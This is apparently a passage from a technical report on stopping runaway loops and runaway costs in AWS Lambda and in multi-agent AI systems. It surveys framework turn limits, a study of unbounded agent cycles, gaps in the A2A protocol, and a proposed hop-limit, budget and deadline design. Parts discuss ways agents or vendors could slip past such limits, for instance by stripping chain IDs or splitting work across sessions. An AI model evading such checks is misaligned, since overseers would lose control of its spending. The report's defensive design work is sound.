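Under SIP's distinction between spirals and loops, the job was a spiral because the task returned to the first function each time with a new marker, which determined the page to fetch. The job would have ended after the last page. The misdirected order is a loop because the function does the same work on every pass and writes the result to the same queue.

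The Lineage field can't show this difference. In both cases it contains a function's hash and a number close to 16, but not the task requested in the message or whether that task has changed.

Comparing the messages would help in some cases but not all. It would catch the test program that Puthran and colleagues provide, which writes the same order back to its queue. In Cui's accident, however, the function modified the file, so every version could be different even though the function would never finish. The pagination job could finish because the other company had a limited number of pages. The customer knew this, but AWS could not have learned it from a count or by comparing two markers.

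Other customers ran into the same limit:

- In *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a customer wanted two functions to repeat a task with short delays until a set time.
- In *Lambda Function Not Executing on 16th Retry with SQS*, a long batch job kept sending itself a new message to get more processing time. It stopped at the 16th round, and its owner found no errors in the logs that explained why.

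Both customers were advised to use Step Functions, an AWS service that runs a planned sequence of steps, which can include loops. These cases show that the limit has stopped useful work, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Defaults and exemptions

Loop detection is free and on by default, so it also protects customers who have never considered the risk. But a default that stops programs already in use can also do harm. In *Re-Enable lambda recursive invocation detection*, a customer reports that AWS switched the feature off for their account to avoid disrupting functions that had called themselves in the previous three months. The customer wanted it back on but had no support plan, so they could not ask AWS support to do it. A similar exemption might also explain why the pagination job stopped in AWS's Virginia region while an identical copy in Ohio ran past 16 calls, although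 the customer running it had never asked for an exemption.

At first, customers could opt out of loop detection only through AWS Support, and only for a whole account, so exempting one intentionally recursive function left all their other functions unprotected. In August 2024, AWS introduced a setting for each function (AWS, 2024). Ngai and Murari explain that this would let customers exempt intentional recursion before AWS extended detection to more services. AWS extended it to S3 seven weeks later.

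The setting has only two values, Allow and Terminate. A customer whose job needs 40 rounds can't raise the limit to 50 and has to remove it for that function by choosing Allow. AWS then stops reporting blocked invocations for the function, so if a later error makes the job run forever, the customer has neither the limit nor its warning. AWS recommends redesigning such jobs to avoid recursion where possible.

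AWS took more than three years to extend the default to the rest of its platform. At launch, the default covered 21 regions, the separate geographic areas where AWS operates its data centres. AWS extended it to all commercial regions on August 31, 2026 (AWS, 2026) and to the Europe Sovereign Cloud on September 10 (AWS, 2026).

If the agents in the pump example all ran as Lambda functions on AWS and communicated through its queues, the count could persist even when agents rewrote the request, because the library would copy the header without relying on the language models to do so. Lambda would stop A's repeated commissions after about 16 runs, though by then A might have ordered 16 reports. If A legitimately consulted B many times in one chain, A's owner would have to exempt it from the limit. In the example, though, B belongs to another vendor and may run on another company's servers, where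 AWS can't require any software to preserve the header.

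## Agent programs: turn limits and the loops they miss

AWS Lambda counts how many times a function has run in one chain, but an agent can loop many times within a single run, and only the agent program can stop that. Developers often build such programs with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop for them. The main frameworks all offer some limit on how long the loop may continue, but Hou and colleagues found 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 published agent projects.

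### One pass through the cycle

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how the company's framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, repeats model calls and tool calls until the model gives a final answer. The model can also hand the task to another agent in the same program, and the cycle then continues with that agent.

The `max_turns` setting limits the number of passes, each containing one model call. Tessl's *core agents*, third-party documentation for version 0.6.0, gives a default of 10. A handoff doesn't restart the count, because the cycle continues in the same run. If the support and billing agents in the tianpan.co essay belonged to one such program, they could pass the customer's complaint back and forth for at most ten model calls by default.

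An agent can also call another agent as a tool and wait for an answer while the second agent completes a nested run. If each run has its own turn limit, the total number of model calls can grow without any run exceeding its limit. With a limit of 10, the first agent can start a nested run on each of its turns, which allows up to 110 model calls in total. A third level raises the total to 1,110, and agents that start several nested runs per turn can exceed that.

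### What each framework counts

| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls in one run | 10 (version 0.6.0) | An error, or a reply the developer has prepared |
| LangGraph | Recursion limit | Super-steps in one run | 25 | An error |
| CrewAI | `max_iter` | One agent's iterations on one task | 25 | The agent gives the best answer it can |
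| AutoGen | Termination conditions | Turns, or signs in a message that the chat is over | The developer chooses | The conversation ends |

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents a program as a graph. Each node does some work, such as calling a model, and the edges determine which node runs next. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the graph advances in super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share one. The recursion limit caps the number of super-steps. LangChain's JavaScript documentation gives a default of 25, and a forum reply in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes a line of the Python code with the same number.

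The limit therefore restricts how long a run can get but not how much it does at each step. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer, nirgi, asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed within a limit of 50. According to the reply, the tool calls had run in about 16 parallel batches, each taking one super-step, so the run used only 33 to 35 super-steps. If the agent had made 600 tool calls in the same 16 batches, the count would have been no higher. SIP's Max-Forwards likewise limits the length of a request's path but not the work done at each hop.

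Some additions to a program use up the limit without doing any of the agent's work. A check that a developer adds before each model call can become a node and take a super-step every time it runs. With a limit of 50, an agent without such checks can call its model 25 times, by the same reply's calculation. An agent with one check before each call and one after it can call its model only 12 times.

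The limit set in the code may also differ from the one enforced. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports setting a limit of 100, which worked on a local machine. On LangChain's hosting service, the same program still stopped at 25, and changing the default through an environment variable didn't help. A limit higher than intended would be harder to notice, because the program would keep working until it looped.

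CrewAI, which organises agents into teams with assigned roles, counts turns separately for each agent and task. *Customize Agents* also lists limits on how long an agent may work on a task and how many requests it may make per minute. The request limit slows a loop without ending it. At ten requests per minute, a loop can still make 14,400 requests in a day.

By default, CrewAI agents can't delegate unless a developer allows it for each agent, which prevents loops between agents in programs that keep the default. But the manual could lead a developer to turn delegation on by accident, because its example under the heading "Disabling Delegation for an Agent" enables it.

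AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations among agents, can end a conversation after a set number of turns or when a function detects a closing message. If the function checks for the word "done" and neither agent writes it, the conversation continues unless there is also a cap on turns.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

An agent may have gathered most of an answer when it reaches its limit, and whether the user gets any of it depends on the framework. LangGraph raises an error and doesn't return the history to the code that started the run. If the developer has saved the history after every super-step, they can recover it and resume the run from the last saved point with a higher limit.

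The reply to nirgi recommends two kinds of limit for this reason. The first caps calls at what the product needs, say 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, and ends the run normally with its results intact. The second is the recursion limit, which is set at five to ten times the longest run the developer expects and serves only as a backstop against bugs.

Legitimate work can also reach a low limit. LangChain's help page for the *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* error gives the example of two nodes that always lead to each other. It adds that a complex graph may reach the default limit without any fault, and shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. But before raising it, a developer has to decide whether the program was looping or just needed more steps, and the error looks the same in both cases.

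### Whether the limit covers the path that repeats

A program can have a limit and still loop forever if the limit applies to the wrong part. Suppose one agent writes a report and a second agent judges it. If the judge rejects the report, the program runs the writer again with the judge's comments. The developer limits each run of the writer to ten turns, and the writer always finishes within them. But each rejection starts a new run with a new count, and nothing limits the number of rejections. After 100 rejections, the writer may have called its model 1,000 times.

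Hou and colleagues designed their search around this problem. They call a cycle covered only if a limit applies to the whole repeating path, so a cap on the inner agent doesn't count when the outer cycle can restart that agent. SIP's back-to-back user agents had a similar fault when they reset the hop limit.

An exit from the cycle doesn't count as a limit either if the model's output determines when the program takes it. In bisheng, one of the projects they examined, a function keeps calling the model as long as its replies contain tool requests. Each web search request adds two messages to the history. The function contains a command to leave a loop, but it ends only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools, and the outer loop then calls the model again. The function stops when a reply contains no tool requests. That probably happens nearly every time, but the code doesn't guarantee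 it.

The tool that performs the search, IAL-Scan, reads a program's code without running it:

1. It finds the model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits.
2. It connects them in a graph, adding the links that a framework creates behind the scenes. In LangGraph, for example, one node can lead to another although neither calls the other in the code.
3. It looks for groups of steps in which the program can return to where it started, and drops harmless ones such as loops that read a file page by page.
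4. For each remaining group, it determines what decides whether the cycle continues. This could be a counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.
5. It reports the group if the cycle can repeat costly actions or keep enlarging the history, and no limit covers the path.

### Sixty-eight unbounded cycles

Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 agent projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, all written in Python with one of eight frameworks. Each project had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The researchers excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves, which left 33 million lines of code.

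The first stage of the search found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then examined the relevant code for each cycle and discarded those that seemed harmless, leaving 74. Two researchers reviewed these independently, agreed on 94.6 percent and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68, or 91.9 percent, as cycles without an effective limit.

| Pattern | Cycles | Projects |
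|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Nearly half of the cycles are retries or repeated tool calls, in which a single agent can repeat its own step without delegating anything. For example, when the model in a customer service assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, with no cap on attempts. In another project, LiteRAG, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. The planner hides the errors from unreadable plans, so a developer might notice only that the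 program is slow.

LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 cycles. The paper doesn't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so this count doesn't establish that these two are more dangerous than the others. Both let developers create cycles without writing an ordinary loop, which makes the cycles easier to overlook.

In all six false alarms, the cycle was real but had a limit somewhere the tool failed to recognise it. In two, the counter was outside the loop. Another relied on a default of three iterations that did not appear in the project's own code, so a human reviewer could easily miss it too.

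The coverage check's contribution to these results is less clear. Without it, the first stage found 365 cycles instead of 340, and the final list had 70 entries, of which 60 were real. But when the researchers repeated the complete search three times, one run also produced a list of 70 that included 60 of the confirmed cycles. The language model's judgement varied enough between runs to explain the whole difference. The model may also have filtered out many of the same cycles as the check, since the code it examined included any possible limits.

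### Why 47 projects is not a rate

Forty-seven of 6,549 projects is about 0.7 percent, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many agent programs are at risk. Published projects may differ from the private programs companies run, and IAL-Scan missed some cycles. The researchers gave the same task to two simpler methods, a coding agent and a language model that read the files one at a time, which raised 239 further alarms, seven of them real. Both methods searched only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious, so nobody has checked what it missed in the other 6,285.

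The figure may be too high in another respect. The researchers confirmed the cycles by reviewing code, which shows that a program could continue without limit but not how often it does. NVIDIA's assistant, for example, loops only while the model keeps returning empty replies. If the model almost never returns two in a row, the missing cap may never cost anyone money.

The search also leaves out repetition that isn't visible in the code. An agent with a limit of 25 turns might search for the same fact 25 times in slightly different words and learn nothing after the second attempt. The tool doesn't flag this agent because its code has an effective limit. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases because recognising them requires judging whether the agent is making progress. A turn limit doesn't measure progress either, but it does cap the number of turns the agent can waste.

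### What each extra pass costs

The cost of rereading the history on every pass follows a simple formula. Suppose the first pass starts with *s* tokens of instructions and task, and every pass adds *t* tokens. The first pass reads *s*, the second *s* + *t*, and the *n*th *s* + (*n* − 1)*t*. Altogether, *n* passes read

*ns* + *tn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With *s* = 2,000 and *t* = 1,000, ten passes read 65,000 tokens and 100 passes read 5.15 million, so ten times as many passes cost about 79 times as much. The text that the model writes comes on top of this.

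Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated text. A provider can store its processing of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, as happens when a history only grows at the end. The last column below assumes that repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them is free.

| Passes | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
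| 10 | 65,000 | 16,400 |
| 25 | 350,000 | 58,400 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 605,900 |
| 500 | 125,750,000 | 13,025,900 |

The last row, at 500 passes, is roughly what a LangGraph developer permits by raising the recursion limit to 1,000, because an agent that alternates between model calls and tool calls uses two super-steps per pass. Caching makes those passes almost ten times cheaper, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of passes. The discount also disappears if the beginning of the prompt changes, as it may when one agent hands a task to another with different instructions.

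A growing history eventually fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. This can end a loop by accident, as the limit on header size did for web requests. But many programs now shorten the history before the window fills. CrewAI does so by default, and *LCM* describes a coding agent, Volt, that replaces old messages with summaries. Shortening the history caps the cost of each pass, but it also removes the accidental limit, so a loop with no other limit can continue indefinitely.

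In ten passes, which might take a few minutes, the loop in the table reads more tokens than the two agents in *Agents of Chaos* used in their entire nine-day conversation. Hou and colleagues also cite user complaints, including a 2024 report to CrewAI titled "allow_delegation=True leading to infinite loop". Such reports are evidence that loops occur outside experiments, but not of how often they occur or how long they last.

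### Delegating only part of a task

Ehrlich and Blackman, who developed Volt, wanted to stop agents from endlessly passing on the same task, but they didn't want a fixed limit on delegation depth. So before a sub-agent can delegate further, Volt makes it state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, Volt rejects the request and tells it to do the task directly.

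If each agent must do part of a task and can delegate only the rest, the remaining part should eventually be too small to divide, and an agent will have to do it. For example, an agent asked to review a program might keep the main file and delegate the tests, and the next agent might keep half of the tests and delegate the rest. A hop limit would stop the chain at the same depth whether or not it was making progress, but this rule would let the chain continue as long as each agent did some of the work.

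Ehrlich and Blackman call this a structural guarantee that delegation will end, but it holds only if the tasks get smaller. A mail server can confirm that one preference number is lower than another, but Volt has only two descriptions written by a language model, and the paper doesn't explain how the program judges them. If each sub-agent said that it would "check the final result" and delegate everything else, the chain would grow almost as if there were no rule.

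There are also three exceptions:

- The first agent may delegate its whole task, because no agent delegated to it. This adds only one step to the chain.
- Agents that can only read and search don't have to follow the rule. They can't start other agents, so they can't extend the chain.
- An agent that splits its work into two or more parallel tasks doesn't have to say what it is keeping. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that tasks side by side don't form a chain.

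The third exception is the most serious. If each parallel agent can split its own task in the same way, the tasks do form many chains. Two-way splits to a depth of 20 would produce more than a million agents at the last level alone. Volt has another tool that starts an agent for every item in a list, and those agents can use it too. The developers report no endless recursion with this tool, "likely because" each level works on a smaller unit. That may well be true of ordinary use so far, but nothing in the rule requires the units to get smaller.

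The evidence for the rule itself is that Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation when they evaluated Volt. They didn't run the same tasks with the rule switched off, so there may have been none to prevent. The evaluation was also a mild test, because it had Volt classify and count items in long texts, which Volt did mainly by sending each item to a model in a separate call that can't delegate.

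Developers can use both the rule and a hop limit. The rule can stop a useless chain at its second step, long before a hop limit would, but a hop limit still works if an agent describes its share of the work badly. Neither restricts how many parallel agents one task can start, so a program that allows parallel splitting also needs a cap on the total number of agents.

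## Agents of different vendors: what a shared hop limit would need

A turn limit covers only the program that enforces it. If A, B and C in the pump example belong to three companies, each company can limit its own agent and the task can still loop among them, because no company's counter covers the whole path. Vendors would have to pass a shared hop limit to one another in a format they all support. The A2A protocol is the obvious place for such a field, but version 1.0 doesn't have one.

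### What A2A sends with a task

Google Cloud's version 1 reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists everything a client can send to a remote agent. A request contains a message, some settings for the reply and optional metadata. No field holds a hop count, delegation depth, path or budget. The `history_length` setting only controls how many earlier messages the server returns.

The fields that could help an agent recognise a returning task mostly change or disappear when another agent delegates it:

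| Field | What it identifies | What happens at the next hop |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID | One message | The sender creates a new one |
| Task ID | One task on one agent's server | The next server generates a new one |
| Context ID | A group of related tasks and messages | The next server usually generates a new one |
| Reference task IDs | Earlier tasks that are relevant to the message | The sender may list some |
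| Metadata | Anything the sender wants to add | The sender may copy it |

The A2A specification doesn't let a client choose the ID of a new task. If A delegates to B, B to C, and C back to A, the three tasks therefore have unrelated IDs.

The context ID looks more promising because it is meant to connect related tasks. B could reuse A's context ID when it writes to C, but C's server may reject an ID supplied by a client, and the specification advises clients not to supply one unless they know how the server will treat it. Agents may also use this ID to decide which earlier messages the model sees, so sharing one ID among three companies could mix conversations that should stay separate.

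The reference task IDs could reveal the loop by chance. A has the ID that B's server assigned to the task A gave B. If B included that ID in its request to C, and C copied it into its question to A, A would recognise it. But the field is meant for follow-up requests, and the specification doesn't require agents to copy it into new tasks.

A2A also has no standard way to report a loop. SIP has separate error codes for too many hops, a detected loop and too many branches. The A2A specification defines nine errors of its own, such as an unknown task or an unsupported file type, but none for these cases. AGNTCY, which develops identity tools for agents, reports that version 1.0.1 followed in May 2026, and its list of task and message fields has no counter either.

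### Adding a counter through an extension

Vendors could add a hop limit to A2A without changing the protocol itself. Google's *A2A Extensions* explains that anyone can define and publish an extension, which is an addition to A2A identified by a web address. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, the client names the ones it wants in a header, and the extension's data travels in the metadata. The examples A2A Protocol lists include extensions for timestamps and for tracing requests, but none for limiting hops.

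The difficulty is getting every agent in the chain to use the extension. According to Aion's documentation, extensions are off by default, and an agent can ignore one it doesn't support. By contrast, an IPv6 router must lower the hop limit whenever it forwards a packet.

An agent can mark an extension as required and reject any client that doesn't support it, but this affects only clients that call it directly. If A and B require the extension but C doesn't support it when B calls, B's count ends at C. If C later adds the extension so that it can call A, but doesn't connect that call to the task it received from B, it will send A a new count. B can avoid this by checking C's Agent Card first and delegating only to agents that support the extension, but it will then have fewer vendors to choose from.

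The values in the extension also come from outsiders. AGNTCY quotes A2A's guide to extensions, which tells agents to treat such data as untrusted. A careful agent would therefore let an incoming hop limit lower its own limit but never raise it.

### Drafts at the IETF

Several IETF drafts from 2026 treat delegation between agents mainly as a matter of identity and permission. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) calls for the receiving side to be able to enforce limits on delegation depth. It describes an architecture and explicitly does not define a new protocol for agents, so vendors would still need to agree on a format. The draft was due to expire on September 16, 2026.

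*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable list of delegations inside an access token, the digital pass that an agent presents to a service. A recipient could count the entries in this list as a mail server counts Received lines. This would work only if each agent extended the token it had received, because an agent that called the next one with its own token would start a new list.

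Other drafts are at an earlier stage. Sarker (2026) lists verifiable delegation chains among the things A2A does not define. In August, Reddy, Sarker and Yao were still working out what agent protocols should be able to do (*Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, 2026). Vendors that want a common hop limit soon will probably have to agree on one among themselves.

### Limits that individual products add

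Some developers have added their own protection to A2A. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, limits the number of turns in each context. Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* gives the limit as 5 by default and 20 at most, and says that it stops two agents from "ping-ponging forever". The limit would stop them if they stayed in the same context. In the pump example, A and B share one context, B and C another, and C and A a third. If every pass round the loop opened new contexts, none would reach five turns.

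Hermes also accepts at most 60 requests per minute from each client. At $0.20 a task, a loop running at that rate would cost $720 an hour. A more effective safeguard is that, by default, a Hermes agent can't pass a task it received through A2A to another A2A agent. If its owner allows this, one of the available tools sends a task to every known agent with a given capability, so a single call by the model can fork the task many times.

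Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, instead looks for signs of a loop in the messages. Its example settings end a conversation after five retries, search for loops within a 60-second window and allow each agent 30 requests per minute. The test sends six messages in one conversation, each a version of "Try again harder!" with a new attempt number. The pump agents would write politely, in separate conversations, and perhaps hours apart, so this check would probably miss them.

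The same toolkit can restrict which skills other agents may request. A could use this to accept searches of its order data and refuse requests to produce reports, much like the classes of message in email. However, the tutorial's sample requests name the skill in a dedicated field, which A2A messages don't have, so the agents would need an extension for this too.

### The budget in *Bounded Agents*

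Muruaga proposes a more complete set of limits. A gateway, a program through which every tool call must pass, keeps a budget for the whole session. The budget has six ceilings:

- delegation depth
- compute cost
- the total damage that the session's actions could do
- the number of effects that nobody can undo
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions in different domains

The ceilings can stay the same or fall at each hop, but never rise. A delegate also inherits what its parent has already used, so an agent cannot get a fresh budget by delegating. The language model has no access to these numbers, so it cannot change them, whatever another agent writes to it.

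Muruaga proves that under these rules the potential damage never grows from one hop to the next. He also ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and the gateway handled all of them correctly, allowing 23 and blocking 76. These results show that the program follows its rules. The paper's larger benchmarks test attacks such as data theft, so they don't show how well the depth and cost ceilings handle loops or runaway bills.

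The proof covers one chain at a time, so it doesn't limit total spending when a task forks. Suppose the ceiling is $5 and an agent has spent $1 before it delegates to two others. If each delegate receives only the record of that $1, each can spend another $4, and the total can reach $9. To keep the total within $5, both delegates must update the same running total or receive separate shares of the remaining $4.

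Muruaga's design also relies on a gateway that all the agents trust, and the budget applies to one session. He acknowledges that an attacker can escape restrictions on earlier actions by splitting the work over several sessions. Between companies, each vendor would probably run its own gateway and start its own session, so the work could escape those restrictions even without an attacker.

Tracking delegation seems to be simple when one company runs the whole system, as it was for AWS Lambda. TrueFoundry, which sells an agent gateway, shows a request that carries the user's identity, an ID for the whole run and the current delegation depth. AgentNet's *A2A Protocol* advertises a limit of five hops, a budget that falls with each delegation and an ID that stays the same along the chain. Both are vendors' descriptions of their own products.

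### Nine tasks or 511

Suppose every task in the pump example costs $0.20 and the hop limit is 8. The agents pass the task round in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, and the limit stops the last C from delegating again. Although A has ordered the report three times by then, the nine tasks cost only $1.80.

Now suppose that every agent splits its task in two. The number of tasks doubles at each hop:

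1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸ = 2⁹ − 1 = 511

The same hop limit now allows a bill of $102.20. With three-way splits, it would allow 9,841 tasks and $1,968.20.

| Limit | Straight chain | Two-way splits | Three-way splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hops | 9 tasks, $1.80 | 511 tasks, $102.20 | 9,841 tasks, $1,968.20 |
| $5 allowance | 25 tasks, $5.00 | At most 25 tasks, $5.00 | At most 25 tasks, $5.00 |
| Both | 9 tasks, $1.80 | At most 25 tasks, $5.00 | At most 25 tasks, $5.00 |

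A lower hop limit is a poor substitute for the allowance. Keeping two-way splits below $5 would require a limit of three hops, which allows 15 tasks, because a fourth hop would bring the total to 31 tasks and $6.20. But a limit of three would also end every straight chain after four tasks and $0.80, however useful the next step might be.

Dividing the allowance can leave part of it unspent. Suppose A starts with $5, spends $0.20 on its own task and gives each of two delegates half of the rest, or $2.40. If each delegate does the same, the next four agents receive $1.10 each, and the eight after them $0.45 each. Those eight have $0.25 each after their own tasks, which isn't enough to fund two more. If they all stop there, the agents have completed 15 tasks for $3.00, and the other $2.00 is unspent, split among the last eight agents.

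A delegate can return unspent money without weakening the limit, because total spending still can't exceed $5. In SIP, by contrast, a finished branch returns even the share of Max-Breadth it used.

### Why agents need the total limit that SIP rejected

SIP's designers rejected a total that never refills because it would have made some calls fail, and the extra requests they accepted instead used very few resources. Agent tasks differ on both points. Each task costs money no matter when it runs, and a partial result is often useful. A phone call either reaches Bob or doesn't, but a report on the pump market that draws on three data vendors instead of five may still be good enough.

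The originator can also add money, which a SIP caller could not easily do during a call. An A2A agent can pause a task and ask its client for input. If the client is working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the question up. A person at the manufacturer could then see that the work has used $5 and decide whether the report is worth another $3. If more money is likely, an agent should pause the task rather than refuse it, because an A2A task that has failed or been rejected accepts no further messages.

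The total limit still has the weakness that worried SIP's designers. If the allowance is too small, useful work stops, and the originator may pay for most of a report and receive nothing. To choose a suitable sum, the originator needs some idea of what the job normally costs.

### When an agent rewords the task

C's question to A and A's original commission share no fields that a SIP-style hash could compare. AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message doesn't name the job. The receiving agent has to infer it from the text.

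AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the client states the skill, action and resource it wants, such as restarting a payment service. Nobody has registered such an extension. With one, A could compare short labels instead of two differently worded texts, though the comparison would depend on B and C choosing labels consistently.

Instead of comparing incoming requests, A can also check the requests it sends. Suppose every task in the chain carries the same random chain ID. When A commissions a market report from B, A's program logs the commission under this ID. When C's question arrives with the same ID, A searches its order records and answers. If A's model instead generates another request to B for a market report, the program finds the earlier commission in its log and blocks the new one. This works however B and C word their requests, as long as they copy the ID.

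Banning repeat orders outright would stop useful work when A has a good reason to order again, for instance because the first report was incomplete. Allowing two or three orders is safer, but the number is a guess. The loop can also continue if A chooses a different vendor each time, and then only the hop limit and the allowance will end it.

### Clarifying questions

Suppose B needs to know whether the report should cover Europe or the whole world. A is the right agent to ask, although it has already handled the task. In SIP terms the question is a spiral, and a simple loop check would reject it.

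A2A lets B ask A a question without creating a new task. B changes the status of its task to "input required", and A answers with the same task ID and context ID. The question uses no hops and can't trigger a check for repeated delegations. If C needs to ask something, it can pause its task in the same way, and B can pass the question on to A.

But two agents could then exchange questions and answers forever within one task without changing the hop count. Each task therefore needs its own limit on rounds, such as the turn cap in Hermes. A low cap may cut off a vendor's agent that needs one more answer, while a high cap allows more waste. Deducting every round from the allowance at least ensures that a longer exchange uses up more of it.

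### New tasks that restart the count

Every delegation in A2A creates a new task, so the hop count restarts unless the delegating agent copies it into that task, just as the count restarts when an email triggers an automatic reply. The agent's program should do the copying, as AWS's library does for Lambda functions, because a language model may omit the number or change it.

A vendor can still remove the chain ID and hop limit, as some CDNs did with each other's headers. If agent C sends agent A a request without them, A can't tell it from a new task. A could refuse to delegate any task that arrives without both values, but C could make up new ones. A signature can prove who added a value, but it can't force C to disclose that two tasks are connected.

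A spending limit protects A even if C is dishonest. Suppose no agent ever spends more on a task than its client has committed to pay. If C offers A $0.60 and A's own work costs $0.20, A can spend at most $0.40 on delegates, even if C has erased the chain's history. Each agent uses up part of the money, so the sum falls at every hop, like the preference numbers of mail relays, and the loop must end.

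The rule works only if agents pay each other per task. Many companies will share data for free or sell access for a flat monthly fee, which leaves no per-task payment to decrease. An agent could answer such requests only from its own records, which is enough for C's question about order figures. The rule would also prevent some sensible investments, such as buying a report for $5 to sell it to ten clients for $1 each.

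### Agents that wait for each other

A chain can also get stuck without adding any hops. If A recognises C's question as part of its own commission and waits for B's report before answering, then A is waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. No agent sends anything, so the hop count stays at three and the allowance doesn't change.

A2A makes such waiting easy. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task finishes or needs input, although another passage in the specification says the call must return immediately. A client can also explicitly ask for an immediate reply and check on the task later. This frees the connection, but C still can't finish its work without A's answer.

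A timeout ends the wait for a reply, and the default in Hermes is 300 seconds. If all three agents used this value, A's wait for B would time out first, because it started first. A would then lose the report, even though B and C might have finished a few minutes later without the order figures.

An earlier deadline at each hop would be better. The manufacturer might allow an hour for the whole job, with A giving B 50 minutes, B giving C 30, and C giving A 10. C then gives up first and tells B that the order figures are unavailable. B still has about 20 minutes to write the report without them. A2A has no field for a deadline, so this too would need an extension.

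Deadlock detection can distinguish a circle of waiting agents from a slow job, which a timeout can't do. A waiting agent sends a probe to the agent it is waiting for, and each agent that is also waiting forwards it in the same way. If the probe returns to its sender, the agents are waiting in a circle, and one of them can give up immediately. But all the vendors would have to support the probe, and its path could reveal who depends on whom.

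### Work that is already done when the limit is reached

By the time an agent reaches a limit, B may already have paid C and emailed several manufacturers for quotes. A2A's cancellation command doesn't help much, because the server only attempts to cancel a task, and some tasks may not support cancellation at their current stage.

The most effective precaution is to check the limits before any step that is hard to undo. Before B pays for data, it should confirm that it has enough hops, time and money to finish the report. The companies could also hold payments until the buyer has received a result, and Muruaga's separate ceiling on irreversible effects would limit how many such steps one job can take.

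A2A does little to stop B from paying C twice if the job restarts. It allows agents to detect duplicate messages by message ID, but doesn't require them to. Even an agent that checks IDs will miss a repeated request if B's model writes it again, because the new message has a new ID. B's program therefore needs to record completed payments under the chain ID and check that record before paying again.

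None of this can undo an email that has already been sent. The agent that stops can only report what it has done, so that someone can apologise to the manufacturers or use their quotes. The report should be stored as a result of the task, because A2A's specification warns that ordinary messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information.

### Vendors that profit from a loop

The owner of a router pays for the capacity that a loop wastes, so it has a reason to stop the loop. But a vendor that charges per task earns money each time the task returns. In the example with two-way splits, the originator's loss of $102.20 is income for the vendors. Even if no vendor causes a loop deliberately, it can continue if vendors are slow to fix a fault that increases their sales.

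AgentNet illustrates how common this arrangement could become. Its agents hire other agents, and every hop is a signed transaction. AgentNet advertises caps on hops and spending, presumably because customers would avoid a platform that surprised them with large bills. A vendor's concern for its reputation protects customers less in a chain of companies, because the originator may not know which vendor let the loop continue.

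A fixed price for the finished report would give B the same incentive that a router's owner has. If A pays B $3 regardless of how many tasks B starts, every unnecessary task reduces B's profit. B might then leave out data it should have bought to save money, so A would need some way to judge the report. An allowance works with either form of payment, but it only limits the loss, since a vendor that knows the limit is $5 may find reasons to spend all of it.

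### A minimal design

The steps below combine the network precedents with the remedies above. They aren't an existing standard, and vendors would have to test them before relying on them. An A2A extension could carry the values. In every step, the agent's program handles the values, and the language model can't change them.

1. **The originator sets the limits.** It creates a random chain ID and chooses a hop limit, a spending allowance and a deadline, for example 8 hops, $5 and one hour.
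2. **Each agent checks what it receives.** It applies its own limits wherever they are stricter. If any of the values are missing, it may answer from its own records but may not delegate. This will turn away some legitimate clients until most vendors support the extension.
3. **It pays for its own work first.** It subtracts its price from the allowance before it starts, and refuses the task if the money or the time is insufficient. Clarifying questions count as work.
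4. **It checks each delegation against its log.** If it has already given the same kind of job to the same agent under this chain ID, it blocks the new delegation after a set number of repeats. It can still complete the task in another way.
5. **It passes on less than it received.** Each delegate gets the same chain ID, one hop fewer, an earlier deadline and a share of the remaining money. The shares together can't exceed what is left. An agent that receives zero hops may do the work itself but may not delegate. A retry comes out of the same allowance as the first attempt.
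6. **It reports why it stopped.** The report names the limit or the repeated delegation, and lists the money spent, the steps that can't be undone, any tasks still running and any partial result. Each client passes this information up to the originator without having to name its suppliers. The originator decides whether to add money or end the job.

Suppose the pump agents follow these steps and each charges $0.20 for its own work. The manufacturer gives A 8 hops and $5. A gives B 7 hops and $3, B gives C 6 hops and $1, and C gives A 5 hops and $0.40 when it asks for the order figures. A finds the chain ID in its log, searches its records and answers. The job has taken four tasks and cost $0.80. If A's model had tried to order the report again, A's program would have blocked it.

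If C had replaced the chain ID and reset the hop limit to 8, A would not have recognised the job. But after paying for its own work, A would have had only $0.20 of C's money left, enough for one more task at B, which B could not have delegated.

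## Who started the request: path records and proof of origin

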